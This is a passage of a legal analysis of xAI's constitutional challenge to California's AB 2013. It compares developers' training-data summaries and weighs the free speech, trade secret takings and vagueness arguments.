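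The climate ruling is published, so it binds later Ninth Circuit panels for now. But it is only preliminary, and either side could ask the full court to rehear the case (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). Judge Wright also has to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If it cannot, the emissions reporting requirements that passed the test could fall too.

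### The sources of a dataset under both tests

Suppose a developer trains a legal chatbot on court websites, other public web pages and a private archive of briefs that no competitor has. AB 2013 requires the developer to disclose information on twelve topics, the first of which is the "sources or owners of the datasets".

This requirement very probably passes the Zauderer test. The source of the data is a fact, and naming the archive does not commit the developer to any opinion. The disclosure takes only one line, and it is reasonably related to helping customers, because a law firm may want to know whether the chatbot learned from real briefs or only from published decisions.

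In *Zauderer* and *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court was concerned with disclosures that discourage or drown out a business's own speech. The disclosure California requires does neither. The developer would argue that losing a secret is an undue burden, but that loss fits more naturally into xAI's claim that California is taking its property. In its argument on burden, LASST cites the model cards that xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already publish, presumably to show that developers can easily produce such documents.

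Under Central Hudson, the result depends on how much detail California demands. If a developer can write "court websites, public web pages and a private collection of legal documents", the requirement should pass, though xAI might argue that even this tells competitors something about its data. If the developer has to name the archive, California must explain how the name helps customers. It could reasonably answer that the name would let a law firm check whether the archive holds briefs from the firm's own state or field of practice. The developer could reply that describing the archive's contents without naming its owner would tell the firm what it needs and make the archive harder for competitors to find.

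A court could decide that case either way. California would have a better chance if it said publicly that general categories of sources are enough, but the law firm would then learn less.

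## Do the published summaries tell users anything useful?

Judge Bernal did not decide whether AB 2013 requires more of developers than customers' needs justify. The answer depends partly on what the summaries look like in practice. Most of those published so far are short and vague, and would be of little help to customers or competitors.

### What the developers wrote

xAI (2025) put its summary at the end of a document about something else, the company's policy on catastrophic risks from its models. The summary takes up about a page and works through the statutory topics in order, without headings. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. Anthropic's document is longer and goes through the required items one by one, according to Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026).

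In the table below, a specific answer states a definite fact about the developer's own data, even if the answer is only "yes". A generic answer is hedged or would fit almost any developer. The grades for Anthropic are based on Goodwin's description and on the passages of the document that Johnston quotes in a critical newsletter article, *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*

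| Topic | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Generic: public internet, third parties, users, contractors, xAI itself | Generic: public data, partners, users, trainers | Generic: public internet, data suppliers, users |
| 2. How the data serves the purpose | Generic: "maximally truth-seeking" models | Generic: understanding language and the world | Generic |
| 3. Number of data points | Specific: trillions to tens of trillions of tokens | Specific: trillions of tokens | Specific but doubtful: "billions of tokens" |
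| 4. Types of data points | Not answered | Specific: text, images, audio, video | Specific: text, images, human preferences, safety data |
| 5. Copyright, trademark, patent | Not answered | Generic: some "may be protected by copyright" | Generic: may include protected material |
| 6. Bought or licensed | Specific: yes, some datasets | Generic: access through partners | Specific: yes, through commercial arrangements |
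| 7. Personal information | Generic: may include it | Generic: may include it | Generic: may include it |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Generic: may include it | Generic: may include it | Generic: may include it |
| 9. Cleaning and its purpose | Generic: to help with training | Generic: to improve performance and accuracy | Specific: partly to obscure sensitive data |
| 10. Collection period | Specific: since March 2023, ongoing | Specific: since about 2018, ongoing | Generic: varies by model |
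| 11. Date of first use | Specific: start dates for eight models | Specific: 2021 | Not answered |
| 12. Synthetic data | Specific: yes | Specific: yes | Specific: yes |

Each company gives five specific answers by this fairly generous count. But xAI and OpenAI are most specific about dates, quantities and synthetic data, which few people would consider when choosing a chatbot. On personal information, all three companies say only that their data may include some.

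xAI's answer on copyright is particularly evasive. The statute asks whether the datasets include any protected material or are entirely in the public domain. xAI replied that they include public domain data and "datasets that xAI has the necessary rights to use". That is a legal opinion about the data, not a description of it. A company that believed copyright law let it train on novels without a license could write exactly the same sentence.

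xAI repeated its sentence about sources word for word, and added a list of training methods, where it should have described the types of data. Readers cannot tell from the summary whether xAI trained Grok on images as well as text.

Even a specific answer can be puzzling. OpenAI writes that it first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021, although it had released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. The 2021 date may refer only to systems that AB 2013 covers, but OpenAI does not explain.

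Anthropic's token count of "billions" is probably too low. Johnston estimates that it is off by a factor of at least ten thousand, and notes that Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Anthropic also refers readers to its system cards, the technical reports on each model, for the period in which it collected public data. Johnston did not find that period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the company's newest public model.

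Other developers' summaries are similar. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google posted a single statement for all its generative AI services, from Ads to YouTube. Google does say outright that some of its datasets include personal data, rather than that they may. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) numbers its answers by topic, but explains the purpose of the data by describing the company's mission to unite emotional intelligence with IQ. QuillBot, a writing-software company, follows the statute's wording in its help page *Does your training data include any data protected by copyright*, and says that its datasets "may include some protected text".

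The Assembly committee worried that developers would write highly technical documents, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). Developers have instead published nontechnical summaries. OpenAI's takes about a minute to read and contains very little information.

### What an illustrator could learn about Grok

Suppose an illustrator in Oakland has posted drawings on her website since 2015 and wants to know whether xAI used them to train Grok.

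An artist with a website can learn from xAI's California summary that the company uses publicly available internet data, so it could have used hers, and that it began collecting data in March 2023. If she had taken her website down before then, xAI could not have copied it directly, but it might have obtained an older copy from someone else. She cannot tell from the summary whether xAI collects images, which websites it visits or whether it has ever paid an artist.

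She would do better to read what xAI publishes for Europeans. The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary of training data, and the European Commission provides a template for it. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) contains several facts that are missing from the California text:

- xAI trained Grok 4.5 on more than a billion images, including "visual art works".
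- It licensed some text and images from rightsholders, but no audio or video.
- It collected web pages with a program called the xAI Web Crawler between January 2024 and June 2026.
- It does not train on posts from users of X, Musk's social network, who have opted out.

The illustrator now knows that xAI trains on art. If her web host keeps records of visitors, she can look for the crawler. She may also want to check her settings on X, since xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* lists X posts as a source of text.

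But she still does not know whether xAI used her drawings. The European template calls for the most relevant domain names, and xAI gave categories such as "community sites" and "document-sharing platforms". To check a particular drawing, she would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to submit a work and learn whether it was used. They found no current transparency policy that requires this, and AB 2013 does not.

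Judge Bernal's example of a customer was a hospital. xAI's California summary does not mention medical data, so it would not help a hospital decide whether to buy Grok.

The accountant who wants to know whether a model has seen this year's tax rules could not find out from the California summaries either. Both xAI and OpenAI say there that they are still collecting data, but neither gives an end date for any model's data. In its European document, xAI says it collected Grok 4.5's data no later than June 2026 and keeps refining the model on newer data.

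xAI's California summary was also out of date by summer. It names models only up to Grok 4.1, while Grok 4.5 went on sale in Europe in July 2026. xAI (2026) published a new edition of its risk policy that June without the AB 2013 disclosure. It is unclear whether the company moved the disclosure somewhere else.

### What researchers have found

There is no known count of how many developers have complied with AB 2013. The closest thing is a case study by Shen and colleagues, ten Stanford researchers who read the documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in January 2026. They considered Anthropic's the most detailed, but concluded that none of the three was specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data or copyright, or to change how developers choose their data.

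The Stanford researchers also considered which purposes a written description could serve if developers answered properly. This is a useful distinction for the tailoring question:

| What a reader wants | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| To avoid products trained on personal data | A clear statement of whether the data includes any |
| To judge whether the sources are diverse | A description of the sources and how the developer collected them |
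| To check whether a developer used a particular person's data or work | Membership access |
| To judge whether the data represents the population | A large random sample or the whole dataset |

AB 2013 could serve the first two purposes. A customer who objects to training on personal data needs only a yes or no, which the statute requires, but developers answered that their data "may" include personal information. The illustrator, however, could not learn from even a perfect summary whether a developer had used a particular drawing, because the law requires developers to describe their data, not to provide access to it.

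Shen and colleagues doubt that better information would necessarily change the market. Most developers train on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who dislikes this may have no alternative. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a summary is true. Food labels have had this problem too, even though government agencies employ scientists to oversee them. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content.

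Developers' summaries are also hard to find. On January 16, the law firm Goodwin wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published documentation in response to the law, but Inflection AI had dated its statement December 22 and xAI had posted its own on December 30. If a law firm following the subject could miss them, an ordinary customer probably would too. AB 2013 requires developers to post on their own websites but does not create a central list.

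Researchers have studied compliance with the European rule more systematically. The AI Accountability Lab in Ireland published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* in August 2026, just after the Commission gained the power to fine developers. The lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 more were missing. It graded 38 of those it found, mostly C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. No developer had named the particular websites it crawled, though the template asks for domains.

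The European results suggest that California would not solve the problem just by adding a template and larger penalties. But the template does seem to help somewhat, since xAI told Europeans more than it told Californians. OpenAI's European summary, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), covers GPT-6 Astra and its later releases, while its California text covers all its systems at once. An article in Tech Policy Press, *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found that open source developers, who publish their models for others to use and adapt, were the most transparent.

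The Foundation Model Transparency Index, another Stanford project, shows how little developers were disclosing just before AB 2013 took effect. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for last with 14. One of the index's questions is how a developer obtains its data. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* lists methods such as crawling the web, licensing data, paying people to create it and generating it with other models.

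xAI's California summary covers most of those methods, so the company could fairly call it a form of transparency. But knowing that a developer both licenses data and collects it from the internet does not help much in choosing between chatbots, because most developers do both.

### Journalists, researchers and lawyers

Shen and colleagues recommend designing transparency laws for expert readers such as journalists and researchers, because full details about training data would overwhelm most consumers.

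Johnston's article shows how this can work. Besides checking Anthropic's token count and looking for the missing dates, he pointed out that the company lists no audio data, although Claude has a voice mode. His readers learned to be cautious about the document. Few customers would have done this work themselves, and without the law he would have had no figures to challenge.

But even experts can learn little from a document that contains almost no information. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, released a model with a short training data document that appears to serve the same purpose as the AB 2013 summaries. The software developer Willison (2026) read it and found "almost nothing of interest". Some of the information in the AB 2013 summaries is also available elsewhere. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training*, a privacy help page, lists much the same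 broad sources as the company's summary.

Authors and artists who want to sue have particular reason to read the summaries, but the most important facts about the books Anthropic collected came out in other ways. Lawsuits revealed that the company had downloaded pirated copies, and it faced a $1.5 billion settlement. Anthropic also hired an executive in 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning. Johnston writes that Anthropic's summary does not mention the pirated collections and appears to leave out the scanning too.

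*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) examined a range of policy proposals and rules and found that they generally require less disclosure than copyright owners would need to enforce their rights. Kieran Maynard notes in his blog analysis of xAI's filing that a coalition of 38 creators' and rightsholders' organizations is dissatisfied with the European rules because it thinks the required summaries also disclose too little to enforce copyright.

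Lawsuits also give developers a reason to be vague. As Shen and colleagues point out, a company that admits to using copyrighted books may help someone sue it for far more than California could claim for an inadequate summary. "May include" is a safe answer because it is almost never false. Similarly, after a new law required food companies to label sesame as an allergen, more of them began listing it as an ingredient, since they were unlikely to face a penalty for reporting too much.

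### What the vague summaries prove

xAI could use these documents as evidence against the law. A page of hedged statements hardly advances the state's interest in helping people choose a chatbot. If this is all that the law produces, California is compelling speech for very little benefit. It also fits xAI's claim that customers care about a model's performance, since nothing in its own summary would persuade them to care about anything else.

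However, xAI wrote that summary, and it has argued that California might well find it inadequate. A company that doesn't say whether it used copyrighted works cannot easily blame the law for the omission. A short summary from a developer that is suing to avoid disclosure is also weak evidence of what the law could achieve if the state enforced it.

California could answer that the summaries show how little the law requires. Goodwin found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had identified any dataset by name, so if their documents comply, a developer can obey the law without revealing its most valuable sources. Writing a summary does not seem very burdensome either. According to Johnston, a detection program classified Anthropic's entire document as AI-generated. If the program was right, the company may have spent very little time on it. xAI could reply that a developer that took the law seriously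 would have to spend more.

California has not said whether these summaries are good enough. If it accepts them, developers can comply easily, but their customers will learn little. If it demands more, the summaries would become more useful, but xAI would have more reason to fear for its secrets. The state's supporters seem to prefer a lenient reading. The lawyers for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology wrote in Tech Policy Press that developers only have to describe their datasets "in general terms". xAI's summary arguably does that for most topics, but it would not help the illustrator or the hospital.

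xAI's European document is good evidence that a more detailed summary does not have to expose a secret. It discloses that xAI trained Grok on art, the size band for the number of images it used, and the kinds of material it licensed, but it does not name any website, licensor or private dataset. A rival would seem to gain little from learning that xAI has more than a billion images. xAI could object that it published these facts only because European law required it to, but they are now public.

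The summaries help California's case more than xAI's. They are fairly strong evidence that developers can comply without revealing much. Their lack of detail is weaker evidence against the law, because it is partly the developers' own choice. But the state has to prove that the law benefits customers, and it cannot do that with documents that almost nobody could use. It would need to show that AB 2013 entitles the public to clearer answers, at least to the law's yes-or-no questions.

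### What a trial could add

The simplest evidence would be how many people read the summaries. OpenAI presumably knows how many people visit its page and how many of them come from companies that might buy its products. Low numbers would help xAI's case, though one visit from a journalist with a large audience could matter more than thousands of others.

Researchers could test whether the summaries change anyone's choice by asking people to try two chatbots and then pick one. Some participants would see no summaries, some would see the ones developers have posted, and others would see versions with plain answers about copyright and personal data. If only the plain answers made a difference, that would suggest the law can help customers but developers' current summaries do not. Researchers could run the same test with people who buy software for hospitals or law firms.

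California could also question xAI's engineers about the summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of xAI's main competitors, have had online since January 2026. The engineers could testify about whether they read the summaries and whether xAI then looked for any new data. If such documents are as valuable to rivals as xAI fears, its engineers should have learned something from them. If they learned nothing, xAI would need to explain why its own summary would reveal more.

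xAI, for its part, could ask the attorney general's staff to mark up its December summary and show what is missing. Their answer would tell the court how much detail the state actually wants, and whether customers would get anything useful in return.

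## Does the law take trade secrets without payment?

xAI says AB 2013 also violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its trade secrets without compensation, a claim that could succeed even if the law passes every free speech test. Judge Bernal did not have to decide what counts as a taking, because xAI had not shown him a particular secret that the law would make it publish.

### How a secret can be property

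The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Takings Clause covers trade secrets. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get its pesticides approved. Federal law let the agency disclose some of this data and use it to evaluate competitors' applications to sell similar products. The Court held that the data was property, and that the agency could not disclose or use it in these ways without compensation if Monsanto had submitted it between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised secrecy. According to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026), the Court has not heard another trade secret takings case since, but it still cites *Monsanto* favorably.

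Publication ends a trade secret but not a patent or a copyright, because a trade secret's owner has only one real power, which is to keep other people from knowing it. Musser adds that AI companies depend heavily on trade secrets because other protection is hard to get. Abstract ideas do not qualify for patents, and a trained model's weights have no human author, which copyright requires.

Trade secret law protects against theft and broken promises, but a competitor who independently finds the same source of data is free to use it.

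The owner must also have tried to keep the information secret, and xAI has a good case that it did. A California court has accepted measures such as telling employees that a secret exists, limiting access to those who need it and controlling who enters a plant. xAI's access limits and staged breaches go further, and its confidentiality policy treats every part of model development as non-public. But the measures in xAI's motion apply to its own staff. xAI does not say in the motion whether the companies that sell or license data to it, which know what they provided, must also keep the data secret.

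### The first theory: losing the right to exclude

xAI's more ambitious theory is that AB 2013 is a "per se" taking, one so direct that a court does not weigh the state's reasons for it. The company relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), about a California rule that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that the rule was a taking because it appropriated the farmers' right to keep people off their land. xAI argues that the right to exclude matters even more for a secret, since a farmer who has to admit visitors still has a farm.

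The comparison is reasonable, but it has two problems. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out one of them, which is that a classic taking transfers property to someone else, whereas publication destroys a secret. xAI responds by citing *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), in which the government had to pay boatbuilders' suppliers after making their liens (claims on unfinished boats) worthless.

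The more serious problem is *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision on Oregon's drug price law. In its March brief to the Supreme Court, xAI complained that the Ninth Circuit had "dismissed out of hand" the idea of a per se taking of intangible property such as trade secrets. Judge Bernal would have had to follow that ruling. xAI's motion cites *Stolfi* on other points, but not in its argument for a per se taking.

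California could also argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a similar condition for data the company submitted after 1978, when it knew the terms and still wanted to sell pesticides. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend this reasoning to a requirement that raisin growers hand over part of their crop. It said that selling produce is not a special benefit the government can withhold as leverage, and that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. California would therefore want a court to treat chatbots more like pesticides than raisins, and xAI would want the opposite.

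The condition is also harder to defend for models already on the market because, as Hattingh notes, a developer that released a model in 2023 cannot go back and keep it out of California.

### The second theory: three factors to weigh

xAI's fallback is that AB 2013 is a regulatory taking, meaning a rule that interferes with property so much that the government should pay. Courts judge such claims under *Penn Central* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let New York City block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. They weigh the economic impact on the owner, its reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action.

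**Economic impact.** The size of xAI's loss depends on what counts as the property. If the property is the fact that xAI uses a certain archive, publication destroys all its value, but if it is the archive itself, xAI loses only part of the value because it can still train models on the data. The company says its competitive edge would disappear either way. Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would do that much damage. For example, a developer with a clever method of filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without explaining the method.

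xAI says that when it began developing models in March and April 2023, nothing suggested that its trade secrets would lose their legal protection. California replied that although generative AI is new, xAI "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny", as quoted in xAI's Supreme Court brief.

Both sides can use *Monsanto*. The Supreme Court divided the company's data by submission date, which suggests that xAI's claim is strongest for information it developed before a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, weaker while the bill was pending and weakest after the governor signed it that September. But Monsanto also lost on the data it had submitted before 1972, when the pesticide law did not specify whether the agency could disclose it. The Court thought that a company in a closely regulated industry should have expected disclosure even without a law permitting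 it, and California never promised AI developers secrecy either.

xAI can distinguish this part of the case. Monsanto handed its data to the government in return for a license, while xAI kept its information to itself. Legislators had also regulated pesticides for decades, and in early 2023 there was hardly any law specific to generative AI. Hattingh thinks this second point favors California, because a company entering a new field should expect rules to follow. He adds that the state already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and menstrual products. He is right that some regulation was foreseeable, but a developer could have expected safety rules without expecting to publish its sources.

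xAI's best argument on the third factor, the character of the government action, is that AB 2013 applies whether or not the public needs a particular fact and doesn't let developers mark anything as confidential. Hattingh acknowledges that disclosure to a regulator might meet some of the public's needs, which would make full publication harder to justify. He also lists uses for the information, such as judging whether someone could have planted harmful material in a model's data. But Musser warns that details about how a developer collects data could help someone plant such material.

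xAI goes further and claims that the law has no valid public purpose at all, because its main beneficiaries are competitors. That argument is unlikely to succeed. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* helped competitors much more directly, by letting them rely on research that Monsanto had paid for. The Supreme Court still found a public purpose, since Congress wanted to avoid duplicate research and get products to market faster.

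### Cigarettes and drug prices

The best precedent for xAI is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), from the federal appeals court in Boston. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to tell its health department what they added to each brand of cigarette, and the department could publish the lists if doing so might reduce health risks. The court blocked the law. According to Musser, no other court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

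However, the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought that publishing a secret destroys the property and is therefore a per se taking. The other would have limited the per se rule to land, but thought the law failed under *Penn Central*. So Hattingh is almost right that nobody has won with a per se theory for trade secrets, but one judge did accept it.

The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result on Oregon's drug price reporting law. According to xAI's brief, the court accepted that the law might force companies to disclose trade secrets but held that drug makers could not reasonably expect secrecy because their industry is highly regulated. The court also thought the law's character weighed against finding a taking, partly because disclosure involves no physical invasion.

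| | Massachusetts cigarettes | Oregon drug prices | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Each brand's added ingredients, in order of quantity | Costs, profits and reasons for price increases | High-level summary of datasets |
| First recipient | State health department | State agency | The public |
| Protection for secrets | Attorney general had to advise that publication was not a taking | Agency withholds them unless the public interest requires disclosure | None |
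| Heavily regulated industry | Yes | Yes | Hardly, in 2023 |
| Takings claim | Companies won | Companies lost | Undecided |

The cigarette case is closer to xAI's on the facts than the Oregon drug case is. It was about what goes into a product, and both sides in xAI's case have compared training data to ingredients. AB 2013 also protects no secrets, unlike Oregon's law, which protects most of them. The Ninth Circuit's main reason for ruling against the drug companies was their industry's long history of regulation, and that reason applies much less to AI.

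But only the Oregon decision binds judges in California, and it leaves xAI with little to rely on beyond the *Penn Central* factors. The cigarette makers also had a specific secret to protect. A list of one brand's additives in order of quantity would greatly help a competitor copy it, whereas AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose how much of each source they used. If xAI could prove that the law exposes an equally specific secret, a court would have good reason to follow the cigarette case as far as the Oregon decision allows.

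### The judge stopped at the first step

Judge Bernal did not need to choose between these precedents, because a court must find that property exists before it can decide whether the state took it. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" did not establish that its own datasets were (order quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

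The Ninth Circuit requires the owner of a trade secret to describe it specifically enough to distinguish it from what people in the field already know, according to PPC Land. xAI made this requirement harder to meet by conceding in its complaint that many developers' datasets overlap. A source that two companies use may still be unknown to a third, but xAI had to say which sources it had discovered itself.

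The rule comes mostly from lawsuits between companies, where a plaintiff that described its secret vaguely could redefine it after seeing the other side's documents. That danger is smaller when the defendant is a state, but the rule still makes sense here because a judge who does not know what the secret is cannot tell whether any of the twelve topics would reveal it.

xAI might object that the judge asked for too much too soon. In *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025), which its motion cites on another point, the Ninth Circuit held that federal law does not require a plaintiff to identify its secrets with particularity before discovery begins. But that only lets a company start its lawsuit, and a preliminary injunction requires much more.

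xAI could also object that the judge based his conclusion on "the Complaint as pled" (quoted in Nathan and colleagues), although the company had also filed two employees' declarations. This objection would matter more if xAI's motion had used the declarations to identify a particular source, but it did not.

### What a specific claim would look like

xAI's own example of legal data shows what was missing. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, the complaint asks whether a developer can simply name "the Internet" as a source or must list "state and federal court websites" or the "Library of Congress". If "the Internet" is enough, the developer gives away nothing. Naming court websites would cost it very little more, since the motion itself calls them obvious.

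Justia and the Government Publishing Office, which the motion describes as less obvious sources, both publish court opinions on open websites, and any competitor that reads the motion will know to look there. xAI could still claim that its combination of sources is secret, since courts have protected novel combinations of public information. It would then have to explain what is novel about the combination and how a high-level summary would reveal it.

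A private collection of legal briefs is more promising. Suppose that xAI had licensed 300,000 briefs from a publisher that sells them to no other AI company. An engineer's declaration could then do five things:

1. Name the collection and say what it adds to the many briefs that anyone can get from court files.
2. Explain how xAI knows that its competitors do not have it, for example by attaching an exclusive license.
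3. Show what it is worth, by giving the price and comparing how two versions of a model, one trained without the briefs, answer the same legal questions.
4. Show that the publisher has also promised to keep the deal secret.
5. Identify the topic that would expose the collection, presumably "sources or owners", and explain why "licensed legal documents" would not be a sufficient answer.

The hardest thing for xAI to show would be that the law requires it to disclose a trade secret. California has not said that developers must name their data sources, and xAI's competitors have posted summaries that do not name theirs. xAI could therefore describe a valid trade secret and still lose because the law does not require its disclosure.

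None of this would require xAI to tell the public about the briefs. It could ask the judge to let it file the declaration under seal, with a redacted version for the public record. Judges usually need compelling reasons to keep court records secret, but protecting a trade secret is a standard one. The state's lawyers would have to see the full version to answer it, so the judge could order them not to share it or use it for anything else. His published opinion could refer to "Dataset A".

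Courts have managed this with much more sensitive material. In the lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI cites, the authors' lawyers could inspect the training data itself, but only in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. xAI also has experience with this kind of litigation. PPC Land reports that it sued a former engineer over trade secrets in August 2025.

### Payment or an injunction?

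Even if AB 2013 takes xAI's property, a court should not necessarily block the law, because the Fifth Amendment allows takings as long as the government pays. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court threw out the company's injunction because Monsanto could seek compensation from the federal government afterward. The Court repeated the principle in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), writing that injunctions are generally unavailable when an owner has an adequate way to get paid.

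xAI did address the remedy in its motion. It argued that California must not enforce AB 2013 because the law provides no means of compensation. The company cited a 2023 decision about a Minnesota law that makes drug companies give some patients free insulin. A federal appeals court let the companies seek an injunction there, because otherwise they would have had to sue for payment again and again. xAI would lose any one secret only once, which makes its case weaker, though it could point out that AB 2013 requires new documentation whenever it substantially modifies a model.

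California could respond that the state constitution requires payment when the government takes or damages private property for public use, and that owners can sue for that payment in state court. xAI does not discuss this option in its motion, but it could reply that such a lawsuit over training data would be new and uncertain. xAI also could not ask Judge Bernal to award the money, because states are generally immune from such claims in federal court. PPC Land's account of the order does not mention payment, and the judge did not need to decide the issue.

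Musser suggests that legislators write a way for companies to claim compensation into the law. The Massachusetts cigarette law had no such procedure, but the pesticide law in *Monsanto* sent some disputes over payment to arbitration. A similar process would make AB 2013 harder to strike down, but it could be expensive for California if many developers had valuable secrets. xAI would still have to identify its secrets so that an arbitrator could value them.

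## Does the law say clearly enough what must be published?

The text of AB 2013 doesn't make clear whether xAI would have to name a private archive of legal briefs, even if the company told Judge Bernal about it. xAI's third claim is that this kind of uncertainty violates the Due Process Clause. The judge found some of xAI's objections weak and put off deciding the others until he had more evidence.

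### The rule against vague laws

A law can be unconstitutionally vague in two ways. It may fail to give people of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it requires, or it may set so few standards that officials can enforce it however they like. In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and annoy passersby. The Court reasoned that people disagree about what is annoying, so the ordinance left the police free to arrest whomever they chose.

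Courts expect more precision when a law affects speech, because people who are unsure what they may say tend to say too little. A disclosure law can instead lead a nervous developer to publish more than the law requires. In its motion, xAI quotes *NAACP v. Button* (1963), which requires "narrow specificity" in such laws. It also cites *FCC v. Fox* (2012), in which the Supreme Court ruled for television networks because the regulator had toughened its policy on isolated swearwords and brief nudity only after their broadcasts.

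xAI's vagueness argument leaves out *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), which helps California. An Illinois village required shops to get a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and one shop complained that it couldn't tell which items the ordinance covered. The Court upheld it. Businesses can be expected to read the rules that affect them and ask officials what they mean, and courts tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil, as they are likely to be under AB 2013. But asking officials only helps if they answer.

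xAI also has the burden of proof on this claim. The thin record therefore counts against the company more clearly here than it does on free speech, where the state has to justify its law.

### "Dataset" and "data point"

AB 2013 defines neither term. xAI asks whether a developer that collects material from a site such as Creative Commons must describe each dataset it finds there, or can simply refer to publicly available information on the internet. In the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy printed, Judge Bernal replied that xAI "seems to understand and use with ease" the word "dataset" in its complaint. The motion also uses the word with ease, defining datasets as collections of stored information and giving a spreadsheet of addresses and emails as an example of a table of data points.

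That is a good answer to the complaint that nobody knows what a dataset is. But xAI's real question is how finely to divide the data, and a developer can know what a dataset is without knowing whether to list its data as one dataset or many. The judge left that question open, noting that xAI had not alleged that the term is ambiguous by industry standards.

The meaning of "data points" is also unclear. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reads "data" broadly enough to include whole creative works, because the statute asks about data "protected by copyright" and US copyright does not protect individual data points. On that reading, a novel could count as one data point or as more than 100,000 tokens, a difference too large for the law's "general ranges" to cover. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all counted tokens, so the industry may already have a standard.

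### 100 words or 100 pages

xAI says it cannot tell whether a "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages long. For example, a developer must describe how its datasets further the system's intended purpose. xAI asks whether it has to reveal how it values individual datasets or can just say that the data makes its models more effective. It also asks whether "yes" is a sufficient answer on intellectual property.

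Judge Bernal acknowledged that the phrase may not be "the picture of clarity standing alone", but he pointed to the "precise list" that follows it. That list settles which subjects a developer must cover, so a legal alert on Conventus Law is wrong to say that the undefined phrase leaves open the types of information developers must disclose. The list leaves open mainly how much detail they must give. Legislators said that general ranges are enough for the number of data points, but they gave no similar instruction about sources.

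The yes-or-no objection is the weakest part of xAI's argument. "Whether" normally calls for a yes or no, and the same list requires a "description" of other things, so the legislature evidently knew how to ask for more detail. The question about purpose is harder, though a developer could reasonably answer it in a sentence or two.

### Topics beyond the twelve

The summary must include the twelve topics but is "not limited to" them, so xAI argued that a developer could cover all twelve and still break the law. Judge Bernal answered that, under Ninth Circuit precedent, criteria are not vague merely because they lack a list of factors. He concluded that an incomplete list is probably clear enough.

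This was his firmest answer, but the comparison is doubtful. An official who weighs a list of factors in making a decision can consider an unlisted one without asking anything new of the public. But the twelve topics tell a company what to publish, and it can't cover a topic it hasn't been told about. Judge Danielle Forrest of the Ninth Circuit seems to have had a similar concern at the November hearing. According to Popular AI, she asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

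The attorney general could largely remove this objection by announcing that the twelve topics are enough. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court said that federal courts must consider any narrower reading of a state law offered by the agency that enforces it.

### "Train" and "development"

AB 2013 requires documentation of the data used "to train" a system, but the summary must cover datasets used in its "development". xAI says the second group is much larger. If its engineers downloaded a collection of court transcripts, examined it and decided not to train a model on it, they would still arguably have used it in development.

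Judge Bernal postponed this question because he wanted evidence about what legislators intended and how the industry uses the two words. He could perhaps have said more, since the meaning of a statute is mainly a question of law and the legislative history is public. In June 2024 the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill as requiring documentation of "the data used to train the system or service". The statute's structure also favors the narrower reading, because the summary is part of the documentation about training data. But "development" also appears in the topics on first use and synthetic data, so it was probably not a mistake.

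xAI makes the gap look wider than it is. Its motion treats training as if it meant only testing, validating and fine-tuning, but the statute says that training "includes" those steps, as the National Law Review notes. xAI's version would leave out pre-training, in which a model learns from most of its data. If training has its ordinary meaning as well, the dispute is mostly about data that developers considered and rejected.

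### Licensed and adapted systems

The judge also put off deciding whether the law covers systems that a company licenses or adapts, because xAI had not alleged that it has any. This was fair to xAI, which claimed in the introduction to its motion that the law gives no guidance on which systems it covers but never developed the point. The ruling leaves the question open for companies that do have such systems.

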